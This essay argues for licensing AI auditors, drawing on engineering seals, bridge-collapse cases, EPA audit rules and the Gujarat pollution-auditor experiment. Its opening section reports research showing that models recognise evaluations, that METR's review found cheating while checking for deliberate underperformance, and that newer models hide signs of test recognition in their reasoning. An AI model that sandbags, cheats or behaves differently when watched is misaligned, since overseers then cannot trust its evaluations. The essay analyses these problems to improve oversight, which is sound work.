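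In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the larger set was already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that the remaining tasks barely distinguished them. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the rate METR later reported.

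If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could complete 40-hour tasks, the test could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. An auditor who had learned to use the tasks a year earlier might have reported "12 hours" and treated that figure as conclusive. In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Tests of how a model behaves face a different problem, because models have become good at telling a test from ordinary use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50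 per cent for guessing.

Needham and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that does may still behave normally. METR went further when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, using AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that such underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many instances of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

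That method may already be losing value, because Steinhardt observes that newer models no longer reveal such recognition in their reasoning. An auditor who learned METR's method in 2025 could now read a transcript with no sign of recognition and wrongly conclude that the model had noticed nothing. None of the engineers' continuing education rules would have required that auditor to learn about the change.

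### Five ways to keep a licence current

A test that auditors use can fail at any point in a renewal cycle. If a board examines auditors every two years, they will work for an average of one year after a failure before the board checks whether they know about it. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold in that time. Annual examinations would cut the average wait to six months, in which task length would roughly triple.

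| Design | Fault it corrects | Main cost | Average wait before a new problem reaches every auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted hours | Auditors who make no time to study | Auditors' time | No limit, since they choose the subjects |
| Annual re-examination | Auditors who no longer know enough | New examination material every year | Six months |
| Qualification by type of system | Auditors who take on unfamiliar systems | More examinations, each with fewer candidates | Depends on how often the board rechecks |
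| One-year licence tied to recent audits | Auditors who have stopped practising | Competent people lose licences for lack of work | No limit, since recent work may repeat old mistakes |
| Central standards | Auditors who all rely on a broken method | A permanent expert staff | Weeks, if the staff act quickly |

Counting hours of continuing education is the easiest requirement to introduce, and a board could make those hours more useful by giving auditors a short test first. In one trial, researchers used a test to direct 26 rheumatologists to training on their weak points, while 63 others chose their own training. The directed group was 36 per cent more likely to make choices based on evidence. The groups were small, but the idea is sensible because people are poor judges of what they do not know. British Columbia's dental hygienists take a 75-question open-book test for the same purpose.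 Five years after the test began, the number of complaints had not changed although there were 9 per cent more hygienists, which is weakly encouraging at best.

An annual re-examination in the form of a two-day audit with planted faults would take about 16 hours, roughly the same as 15 PDHs. It would add more work for the examiners, who would need new faults every year. Some medical evidence supports testing this often. Main and Anderson report that skills in emergency airway care and defibrillation decline within four to six months of training, and keyhole surgery skills within six to eight months. An auditor who does several audits a year would probably lose less skill.

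Repeated tests would also fail many good auditors. If a good auditor has an 80 per cent chance of passing the practical examination, the chance of passing at the first attempt five years in a row is 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The board should therefore promptly retest anyone who fails at renewal, and suspend only those who fail again.

Aviation ties pilots' qualifications to the aircraft they fly. An American pilot needs a separate type rating for each type of airliner. Airline captains also take a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator course in between. A similar rule for AI auditors would stop someone who has only tested chatbots from certifying an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

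An airliner type stays in service for decades, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Auditors' ratings for individual models would be out of date almost immediately. A board could instead rate auditors for broad kinds of system, such as agents with internet access, but it would then have to decide when a new kind had appeared. Each extra rating would also need its own examination, and the field would struggle to find enough candidates for even one.

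Short licences help only if renewal depends on a requirement, such as having completed two audits in the past year. This would remove people who audited one model in 2027 and nothing since. It would also penalise anyone who took a year of parental leave, so the board would need a quick way to relicense them, perhaps through the practical examination. The greater danger is that a few developers buy most of the audits and could end the licence of an auditor who criticised them by hiring somebody else.

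Central standards do not depend on each auditor learning about a new problem independently. When the Federal Aviation Administration learns of a dangerous defect in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive that requires owners to inspect or repair the aircraft by a deadline, regardless of what their mechanics learned at college. An AI regulator could issue similar notices about audit methods. California's agency could do so under its power to adopt professional standards.

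A notice in March 2026 might have told auditors to report the full confidence interval for results on METR's tasks, and to stop using those tasks to show that a model was below a limit inside that interval. Another might now forbid auditors from treating written reasoning that does not mention being tested as proof that a model had not recognised a test. A third could warn that passing SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, does not show that code is good enough to use, because human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed.

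The regulator would need staff who follow the research closely and can write a notice in weeks. A long public consultation before each notice would take too long, but the staff could consult afterwards and correct mistakes. Mistakes would matter more than usual because a bad notice would mislead every auditor at once. If notices required every auditor to run the same test, developers could also train their models to pass it. Most notices should therefore rule out methods and conclusions known to be unsound and let auditors choose among the rest.

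Auditors may read a notice and still lack the skill to follow it, so the best arrangement is probably to combine notices with a yearly practical examination on the problems they describe. Only people who sign reports would have to take it. At first that might be ten or twenty people, few enough for the examiners to question each one about their reasoning. Passing would be much better evidence of skill than a certificate for 15 hours of lectures, so the board could waive the hours for anyone who passed.

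## The seal and personal responsibility

Engineers must pass examinations and complete supervised work before they may use a seal. Sealing a document ties it to one engineer, so anyone who relies on it knows whose judgement it rests on and whom to blame if that judgement was careless.

### What an engineer certifies

The 2022 edition of NCEES's *Model Rules* requires engineers to seal, sign and date every final drawing, calculation or report that goes to a client or a public agency. This certifies that the engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it. Drafts need no seal if they are marked as preliminary in large bold letters. Another rule allows engineers to seal only work that conforms to accepted engineering standards and protects the public. A seal is therefore a claim about who controlled the work and about its quality, but not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

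The rules define responsible charge by four conditions, all of which the engineer must meet and document:

- the client asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work directly
- the engineer supervised the work and contributed to it before it was finished
- the engineer reviewed the final version
- the engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them

The second condition rules out selling a seal on someone else's finished drawings. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* confirms that reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not enough. Oklahoma also forbids unlicensed people from doing engineering work and then having a PE seal it. An engineer who takes over a project from another must redo all the professional work, including calculations and building code research, and may keep only work such as the drafting.

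Auditors could follow these rules even though they examine other people's work, because they would seal only the audit report, not the model or the developer's own risk report. A senior auditor can choose the tests, supervise the people who run them and change the conclusions, which is enough for responsible charge of the audit, though not of anything the developer did.

### Discipline, lawsuits and insurance

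A licensing board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who seals bad work, but people who have lost money or suffered injuries have to sue for compensation, usually by claiming negligence. The court asks whether the engineer took the care that a reasonably competent engineer would have taken in the same circumstances. Lawyers call this the standard of care. Other engineers normally testify about what it required, and an engineer can meet it even if the design fails.

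A warranty is much stricter than the standard of care. IRMI's *New Owners Design Warranty in Missouri* describes a contractor's lawsuit against a school district over a defective electrical design. The court held that the district had warranted the design to be "free from significant defects", so the contractor did not have to prove that the designers had fallen below the standard of care. According to vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*, some Missouri litigants have sought a similar result against engineers by arguing that sealing a drawing creates duties beyond the standard of care. If courts accepted that argument, a seal would be close to a guarantee.

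Engineering firms usually buy professional liability insurance, which covers negligence but commonly excludes guarantees that go beyond the standard of care. An engineer who writes "this building is safe" may therefore take on a larger liability that the policy doesn't cover.

An AI auditor would face a harder version of the same problem. Experienced evaluators disagree about basic methods, so a court would hear conflicting accounts of what a competent auditor does. Insurers would have few past claims to use in setting premiums.

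### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case about a seal arose from the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, on 17 July 1981. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby when the walkways fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the collapse happened.

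The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods, so the fourth-floor connections held up only the fourth-floor walkway. Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, had trouble with this design and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there to the second-floor walkway. The second-floor walkway would then hang from the fourth-floor one, and the fourth-floor connections would have to hold up both.

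This doubled the load on connections that were already too weak. The National Bureau of Standards, which investigated the collapse, found that the connections as originally designed had 60 per cent of the strength required by the city's building code, and that as built they had 31 per cent. If one connection failed, the others could not carry its load.

Daniel Duncan was the project engineer at G.C.E. International, the firm responsible for the hotel's structural engineering. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, supervised Duncan and put his own seal on the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure anyone else had. When a technician at the firm asked about the new rods, Duncan replied that the change was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also told an architect the change was sound, although he had not done the calculations needed to check.

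The firm had another chance to find the mistake. During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm later reported that it had checked the suspended bridges "and found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

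Duncan and Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the steel fabricator. Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for drawings made by people over whom he had no authority, a position that sounds much like the principle behind responsible charge. But G.C.E.'s drawings did not indicate that Havens was supposed to design the connections, and Havens reasonably assumed that the engineers had already done so. G.C.E. also had a duty to review the drawings Havens sent back, and it approved them without checking the connections.

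The court held that custom could not override the licensing statute. Under Missouri's law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans became responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none. The court called his responsibility non-delegable, meaning that he could give the work to other people but still had to answer for it. (The 2005 version of the statute, on Justia, makes engineers responsible for the documents they seal, which is narrower.)

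A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and found both men guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's authorisation to practise. In 1988 the appeals court upheld the revocations. It reversed only the finding that Gillum had committed misconduct over the atrium check, because the board's complaint had not included it.

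### A beam and 300 tests

The board could prove that the Hyatt connections were inadequate because it could compare them with a building code. Suppose a beam has to carry 50 kilonewtons of permanent weight and 40 of people and furniture. A common American method multiplies the first figure by 1.2 and the second by 1.6, for a total of 124, in case the real loads are heavier than expected. If the beam's calculated strength is 150, the engineer reduces it by a tenth to 135, in case the steel is weaker than expected. Since 135 is more than 124, the beam passes. Another engineer can repeat the calculation in minutes. The safety margins come from decades of tests and failures, so the engineer who signs does not have to establish them.

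An AI auditor has no such code. Suppose the auditor asks a model for dangerous help in 300 independent tests and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That limit still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. To bring it down to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

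Even the 1 per cent limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 300 tests were in English, but 5 per cent of real requests are in other languages, in which the model fails half the time. It would then fail 25,000 times in a million uses even if it never failed in English. People who want dangerous help are also unlikely to behave like a random sample of users, because they will keep rewording a request until something works. And if the 300 tests were ten variations on each of 30 scenarios, the auditor might learn little more than it would from 30 tests, which would put the limit near 10 per cent.

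The tests are still useful. A single failure would have shown that the safeguard can break, and 300 refusals are good evidence against a failure rate of 5 per cent. An auditor could honestly sign a report that gave the model's version, the source of the tests, the 1 per cent limit and the languages left out, but not a statement that the model is safe.

### What a signature can mean

An auditor's signature might certify that the auditor followed a procedure, that the developer met a rule, or that the system is safe. Readers can easily mistake one of these claims for another, so the law should specify which one the signature certifies.

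| What the auditor certifies | Evidence needed | How a true statement could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I followed this procedure" | Records of the auditor's own work | The procedure was a poor one |
| "The developer met this rule" | The rule, and enough access to see what the developer did | The rule did not cover the danger |
| "This system is safe" | Knowledge of how the system will behave in all important uses | It could hardly mislead if true, but nobody can yet establish it for a frontier model |

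A statement about procedure is the easiest kind to prove false, even though it sounds weak. G.C.E. reported that it had checked the walkways, for example, and the firm's own records and testimony could contradict that. A board that received a similar statement from an AI auditor could ask for the test logs. In California, an auditor who signs a covered audit is mainly making a statement about procedure, namely that the audit met the act's requirements.

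The lead auditor's signature in Illinois goes further because it certifies the results of a compliance audit of the developer. The value of that certification depends on what the developer promises in its safety framework, and a developer can make itself easier to certify by promising less. If it promises to test for biological misuse before release, an auditor can check whether it did. If it promises only to "take appropriate measures", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, so the signature expresses an opinion.

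For now, a state should ask auditors to certify their procedure and the developer's compliance, and to describe the remaining danger without certifying that it is acceptable. The developer that wants to release the model, or a regulator, must still decide whether the danger is acceptable, and neither should be able to use an auditor's seal to avoid that decision.

### Large teams

A frontier audit might need a biologist, a cybersecurity specialist, a statistician and several people to run the tests. No lead auditor could check all their work in detail. Engineering firms have the same difficulty. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on anonymized cases, considered a chief engineer who trusted the people he had hired and sealed plans for more projects than he could review. According to *BER Case 20-02*, the board held that responsible charge required him to be involved in establishing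 the design concept, and that trusting good colleagues was not enough.

Engineers can divide responsibility. The Texas Administrative Code requires each licence holder who worked on a document to seal it and add a note describing their part. NCEES's rules allow one engineer to coordinate a whole project if the engineer responsible for each technical part seals that part.

Divided seals would suit AI audits well, but each part would need a licensed specialist, and the field may have only a handful of licensed auditors. A state could let unlicensed specialists sign for their parts while the lead auditor takes responsibility for choosing them and combining their findings. The lead auditor should also certify that the parts together cover everything important. In the Hyatt walkway collapse, the engineers and the fabricator each assumed that the other had designed the connections that failed.

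### Evidence from the developer

Auditors often have to rely on tests that the developer ran. NSPE's *BER Case 20-06* describes a similar problem with an alarm system. An engineer sealed a manufacturer's plans after changing a panel and designing a connection to existing speakers. The ethics board concluded that he did not have responsible charge of the manufacturer's work, because he neither controlled nor supervised the manufacturer, which was an independent contractor.

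North Carolina now lets engineers take responsible charge of work by people they do not employ. According to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*, the engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress and must be able to answer questions about it. An AI developer is unlikely to give an outside auditor that much authority over its internal tests.

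The auditor can still check some of the developer's test results by repeating them. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 results and 5 per cent of them are wrong. If the auditor picks 60 at random and repeats those tests, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one wrong result. This would take two or three days. But it cannot reveal tests that the developer ran and left out of the report, so the auditor also needs the computer logs that show which tests were run. The signed report should distinguish the results that the auditor obtained, those the auditor repeated, and those the auditor accepted without checking.

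### Models that change after the audit

Under NCEES's rules, anyone who revises a sealed document must describe and date the revision. If someone other than the original engineer makes the revision, the engineer in responsible charge of it must seal it too. A digital signature must become invalid if any data in the document changes.

An auditor could apply the same method to a model by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. This would prove which model the auditor tested. But developers also alter the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use and the filters around it. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous without changing its files, so the signature would have to cover the instructions, tools and filters as well.

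Developers change their AI systems so often that requiring a new audit for each change would be impractical. A more practical rule would keep the auditor's signature valid after a small change if the developer reruns an agreed set of tests and sends the auditor the results. The signature would lapse if the developer added a tool, gave the system internet access or removed a safeguard. The auditor should define in the report which changes count as small, before the developer has a particular change it wants to make.

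### Evaluations run by AI

AI tools can now write test questions, hold thousands of conversations with a model and grade its answers. Engineering bodies have been working out what a person may seal after using such tools. NCEES adopted a position in 2025 under which engineers keep full responsibility, check AI outputs independently and document the methods and data behind them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this position to the state's licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that it was not yet law or rule there.

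NSPE's ethics board gave a more detailed answer in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board decided that the engineer had kept the report under proper direction and control but had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It also criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the tool without permission. An AI auditor who pasted a developer's unredacted risk report into a competitor's chatbot could do far more damage.

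The decision is hard to reconcile with NSPE's view that reviewing finished work is insufficient, since the engineer mostly reviewed a report that AI had drafted. The likely explanation is that the engineer had studied the site for more than a year, supplied the information and directed the drafting. An auditor who knew the model well and designed the evaluation could make a similar case, but not one who asked an AI agent to "audit this model" and read the result.

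NSPE is still developing its guidance. Its AI Workgroup has been talking to engineering firms, academics, insurers and lawyers about the risks of AI, including AI agents, and is considering policy recommendations, according to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*. In September 2026 the society offered a session on how managers should apply responsible charge to AI tools. The description in NSPE's *Leading Engineers Through Change* says that the experienced reviewer in the groundwater case had retired and nobody had replaced them. It attributes the loss of review to the organization rather than the tool. The session recommends more checking for work with more serious consequences, and a record of what nobody checked.

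North Carolina's engineering board sets the strictest test. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be able to reproduce an AI tool's output without any AI program. An auditor who spent five minutes reading each of 10,000 AI-graded conversations would need more than 800 hours. If the guideline means that an auditor must be able to redo everything by hand, it would rule out most large evaluations. A more reasonable requirement would be to have people grade a random sample of perhaps 200 conversations, which takes about 17 hours, and report how often they disagree with the AI grader.

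Asking a second AI tool to check the first is a poor substitute for personal review. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a patent attorney who used one tool to draft court arguments and another to review them, but erroneous citations still reached the court. Two models may make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar data, and an AI grader may miss the behaviour that the tested model has learned to hide.

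### Losses nobody can pay

G.C.E. earned $247,500 for its work on the Hyatt. Victims and their families later received at least $140 million in settlements and judgments, more than 500 times the fee. The gap could be far larger with AI. If a frontier model caused a billion dollars of damage and its auditor had $5 million of insurance, the policy would cover 0.5% of it. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no insurer could cover the losses.

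Unlimited liability would not make auditors proportionately more careful, because they cannot lose more than they own. Good evaluators would probably refuse to sign, or would add so many disclaimers to their reports that the signature meant little. The developer should carry most of the financial risk, since it controls the model and earns the revenue. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund, and the law limits their total liability.

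An auditor's liability for honest negligence could likewise have a limit, perhaps a multiple of the fee, with no limit for fraud. Losing the licence would then matter more than being sued. Losing a career is a serious penalty for an individual, whatever the size of the disaster, and a company cannot bear it for them.

### The power to refuse

Supporters of licensing argue that the signature gives the signatory power as well as a burden, because a project that legally needs a signature cannot go ahead without one. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) applies this argument to the people who build AI. Sharma thinks that AI engineers often do not know how to build better systems or have instructions not to. She argues that licensing them would shift control over system design from companies to engineers.

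NSPE wants similar power for the people who oversee AI. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that a licensed engineer or certified person should have authority to approve or reject the process and methods of an AI project. In comments to the White House budget office, it recommended third-party verification with a professional engineer in responsible charge. That recommendation goes further than its general position on AI.

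The argument is good where the law requires the signature and the person who refuses is hard to replace. Neither was true when the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A more senior manager signed instead, and seven astronauts died the next day. McDonald's refusal had no legal force, and NASA needed only somebody from the company to sign.

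Engineering rules are meant to prevent this by adding a duty to speak. When someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers the public, NCEES's rules require the engineer to notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". North Carolina's version is more specific. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), the engineer must tell the employer, the client, the contractor, other affected parties and regulatory agencies about the possible consequences. The model rules on confidentiality exempt disclosures that the law authorises or requires.

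An AI auditor would need the same exception, written clearly enough to override a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor would also need somebody to tell, and it is not obvious who that would be in a state with no agency that understands AI risk. It is not always clear when the duty applies, either. An engineer who finds a connection with 31 per cent of the required strength knows that people are in danger. An auditor may find only that the developer's evidence is too weak to rule out a danger, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. If auditors raised an alarm after every such finding, people would soon ignore them.

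A refusal to sign could therefore trigger a separate, milder report. Within a few days, the auditor would send the regulator a short statement of the reasons, without having to claim that disaster was near. The developer could hire another auditor but would have to share the first auditor's statement, and the second auditor would have to answer it in the signed report. A developer could still look for a more agreeable auditor, but there would be evidence of the search. Preventing it depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

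### How a board would discover a bad audit

The Missouri court made clear that Duncan and Gillum could be disciplined as soon as they approved the defective design, whether or not anything collapsed. Yet the board did not file its complaint until February 1984, more than two and a half years after the walkways fell and after federal investigators had worked out why. The third-floor walkway did not fall, although the court noted a "high probability" that it would have failed during the life of the building. Without the collapse, the board might never have learned that any of the walkways were defective.

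Margaret Whelan, who runs Arizona's optometry board, wrote in NCEES's newsletter in August 2026 that investigations used to begin mostly after egregious, visible failures, and that boards now rely on more rigorous, data-driven methods. She sees the absence of bridge collapses as their greatest success. But a board that licensed AI auditors could also see no disasters while bad audits were common, because the audited models might not have caused one yet.

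AI harm is also harder to trace than a broken connection. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects some applicants, each of them sees only their own rejection. If criminals use a model to write malicious software, investigators may never learn which model they used. Even when someone discovers the harm, it does not prove that the audit was bad, because an auditor who correctly reported a failure rate of at most 1 per cent had allowed for some failures.

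Complaints would help, especially from junior auditors and developers' employees, who can see whether anyone did the work. The client has much less reason to complain, because a lenient audit gives it what it wanted. Boards should therefore check audits without waiting for complaints. They could require auditors to keep their test logs, then have another team repeat a random sample of audits. If a state had ten audits a year and repeated two of them, an auditor who signed one a year would have a 67 per cent chance of having at least one repeated within five years. A regulator could also arrange for a developer to hide a known fault in the material it gives an auditor, much as inspectors send test weapons through airport security.

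Repeated audits would be expensive, and the second team might be wrong. Developers would also need to keep the original version of the model available for the second team to test. If the teams disagreed, the board should first check whether the original auditor did the work they claimed. It may be unable to decide which team was right about the danger, but it can find out whether someone ran the 300 tests.

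## Independence when the client pays

An engineer who designs a bridge and the client who pays for it both want it to stand up. An auditor's client may only want a favourable report, and can hire someone else next year if it does not get one. Engineering licences developed around design work, where this conflict of interest is milder. But some professional engineers check other people's work, and their record shows how much a licence helps when the client does not want problems reported.

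### A licence without independence, and the reverse

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on PEs to check sites that its own inspectors cannot visit often. Under its oil spill rules, a PE must certify a site's plan for preventing spills, though small sites with a clean record can generally certify their own. The PE attests that the PE or an agent has visited the site, and that the plan is adequate for it and follows good engineering practice. EPA's 2015 rules on coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations, also require a "qualified professional engineer" to certify things like the stability of the dams around ash ponds.

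Both rules let the company use an engineer it employs. EPA relies on the licence to keep that engineer honest, since a state board can revoke it.

EPA took the opposite approach with chemical plants. In 2016 it proposed requiring an independent audit after a serious accident, with a PE on each audit team. After responding to public comments on the PE requirement (EPA, 2016), it left the requirement out of the final rule. Auditors had to know the regulations, have experience with that type of plant and be trained in auditing, but they did not need a licence. EPA was worried about a shortage of independent auditors, and explained in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) that the revised qualifications would make suitable ones easier to find.

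The plant's owner would choose the auditor and decide whether the auditor was qualified. Some commenters wanted an accreditation scheme, but EPA thought it would add time and cost. One state agency warned that if the owner hired the auditor, the process would need an oversight committee to be truly independent. EPA accepted a sensible compromise on the audit team, under which the leader had to be competent and independent but the plant's staff could join because they knew the site.

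EPA expected about 150 plants a year to need an audit, at a total cost of $9.8 million, or roughly $65,000 each. It never found out whether the audits worked. EPA (2019) rescinded the requirement, preferring to enforce existing rules at the worst plants rather than impose new ones on plants that mostly prevented accidents well. In 2024 the agency brought back audits for plants that had reported accidents, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. In February 2026 it proposed either abolishing them again or requiring them only after two accidents in five years, according to the consultancy ALL4. Few firms would train auditors for a market that each new administration might close. AI auditors could face the same uncertainty if their work depends on one contested rule.

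### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing six people and injuring ten. An engineer from an outside firm had reviewed the design and put a professional seal on letters certifying that it met the requirements.

Florida's transport department required an outside review for complex bridges. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had planned to have another of its own offices do the review. After the department objected in June 2016, FIGG asked outside firms for bids. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) reports that Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000, and two others bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day, Louis Berger accepted $61,000 for the same work and agreed to finish in seven weeks instead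 of ten. The builder covered the cost, but FIGG chose the reviewer and negotiated the terms.

Louis Berger's engineer made a computer model of the finished bridge as a single structure, but did not analyse the stages of construction or the nodes, the joints where the bridge's sloping members meet the deck and the canopy. The engineer told investigators that the original suggestion had included checking the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money for it. The bridge failed at a joint during construction. FIGG had underestimated the load on that joint and overestimated its strength.

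The sealed letters certified that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. Those requirements included checking the bridge at each stage of construction, so the engineer had certified more than the review could support.

Louis Berger was also unqualified for the job under Florida's rules, which required at least three PEs with five years' experience each in designing complex concrete bridges. The department had turned the firm down in 2013 but later mistakenly listed it as qualified on its website. The firm told FIGG it was qualified, and FIGG did not ask for the official letter. The department did not check its own records when the sealed certificates arrived.

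The NTSB found that FIGG's calculation errors were the probable cause of the collapse and that the inadequate review contributed to it. Everyone involved had known about cracks more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept, yet nobody closed the road. On the day of the collapse, workers were tightening steel rods inside the damaged part of the bridge, a design change that no independent engineer had reviewed.

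The agency made eleven recommendations, including that reviewers check the forces on every joint and prove their qualifications before sealing anything. None changed who hires the reviewer or sets the fee. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the firm's excuse about money "disingenuous and unconscionable". That is a fair criticism of an engineer who seals a certificate, but a fee that does not cover the work will tempt the next reviewer to skimp too.

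It is hard to know how much the fee mattered in Florida, because the reviewer also lacked the required experience. A better-qualified firm might have refused the job at that price, or it might still have skipped checking the joints. An experiment in India separated competence from incentives much better.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules already dealt with competence, as private audit firms used teams of four with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing a false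 report.

The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. At random, they put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

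- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

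Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at plants in both groups. The auditors did not know that anyone would check the plants that were still under the old system. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| Result | Plant chose and paid | Auditor assigned and centrally paid |
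|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of boiler dust just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of boiler dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for boiler dust, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

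Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the assigned plants. Each firm had the same qualifications under both systems, so the difference must have come from the terms on which it was working.

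Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. When the researchers measured it again about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced those limits. It rarely closed a plant for a small breach, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when pollution was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the effect, and the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings.

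The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they called these figures tentative. They could not tell which of the four parts helped most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The higher fee alone was probably not enough, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures.

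The parts also depended on one another. Central payment would do little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor would still need a fee that covered the laboratory work. In Florida, too, the reviewer accepted a fee and then found that it did not cover the analysis.

### How far the result carries over

The Gujarat results are strong evidence that training and certifying auditors will not ensure honest reports while the client controls their income. Auditors there already risked losing their certification, but that threat did not keep their reports honest when nobody repeated their measurements. A licence might still add something Gujarat's certificates lacked, such as a stronger professional culture or a board that investigates.

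The AI market has only a handful of developers, and its audits are harder to check. The colleges could check a pollution reading by measuring the boiler's smoke again with the same instruments. But two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so it is harder to pay them for accuracy. A regulator could pay for accuracy only on the parts of an audit that have a known answer, such as faults planted in the material.

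The regulator in Gujarat could also close a factory. Where a government has no power to delay an AI model, an honest report will change the developer's behaviour only if customers, investors or the public react to it.

AI auditors are likely to depend more on each client than Gujarat's plant auditors did. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so losing one could take away as little as a fifteenth of its work. An AI evaluator with four paying developers would lose a quarter of its income if one left. However, when there are only a few auditors, each has a visible reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think this can encourage better work, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight. Credit rating was one such market before the 2008 financial crisis.

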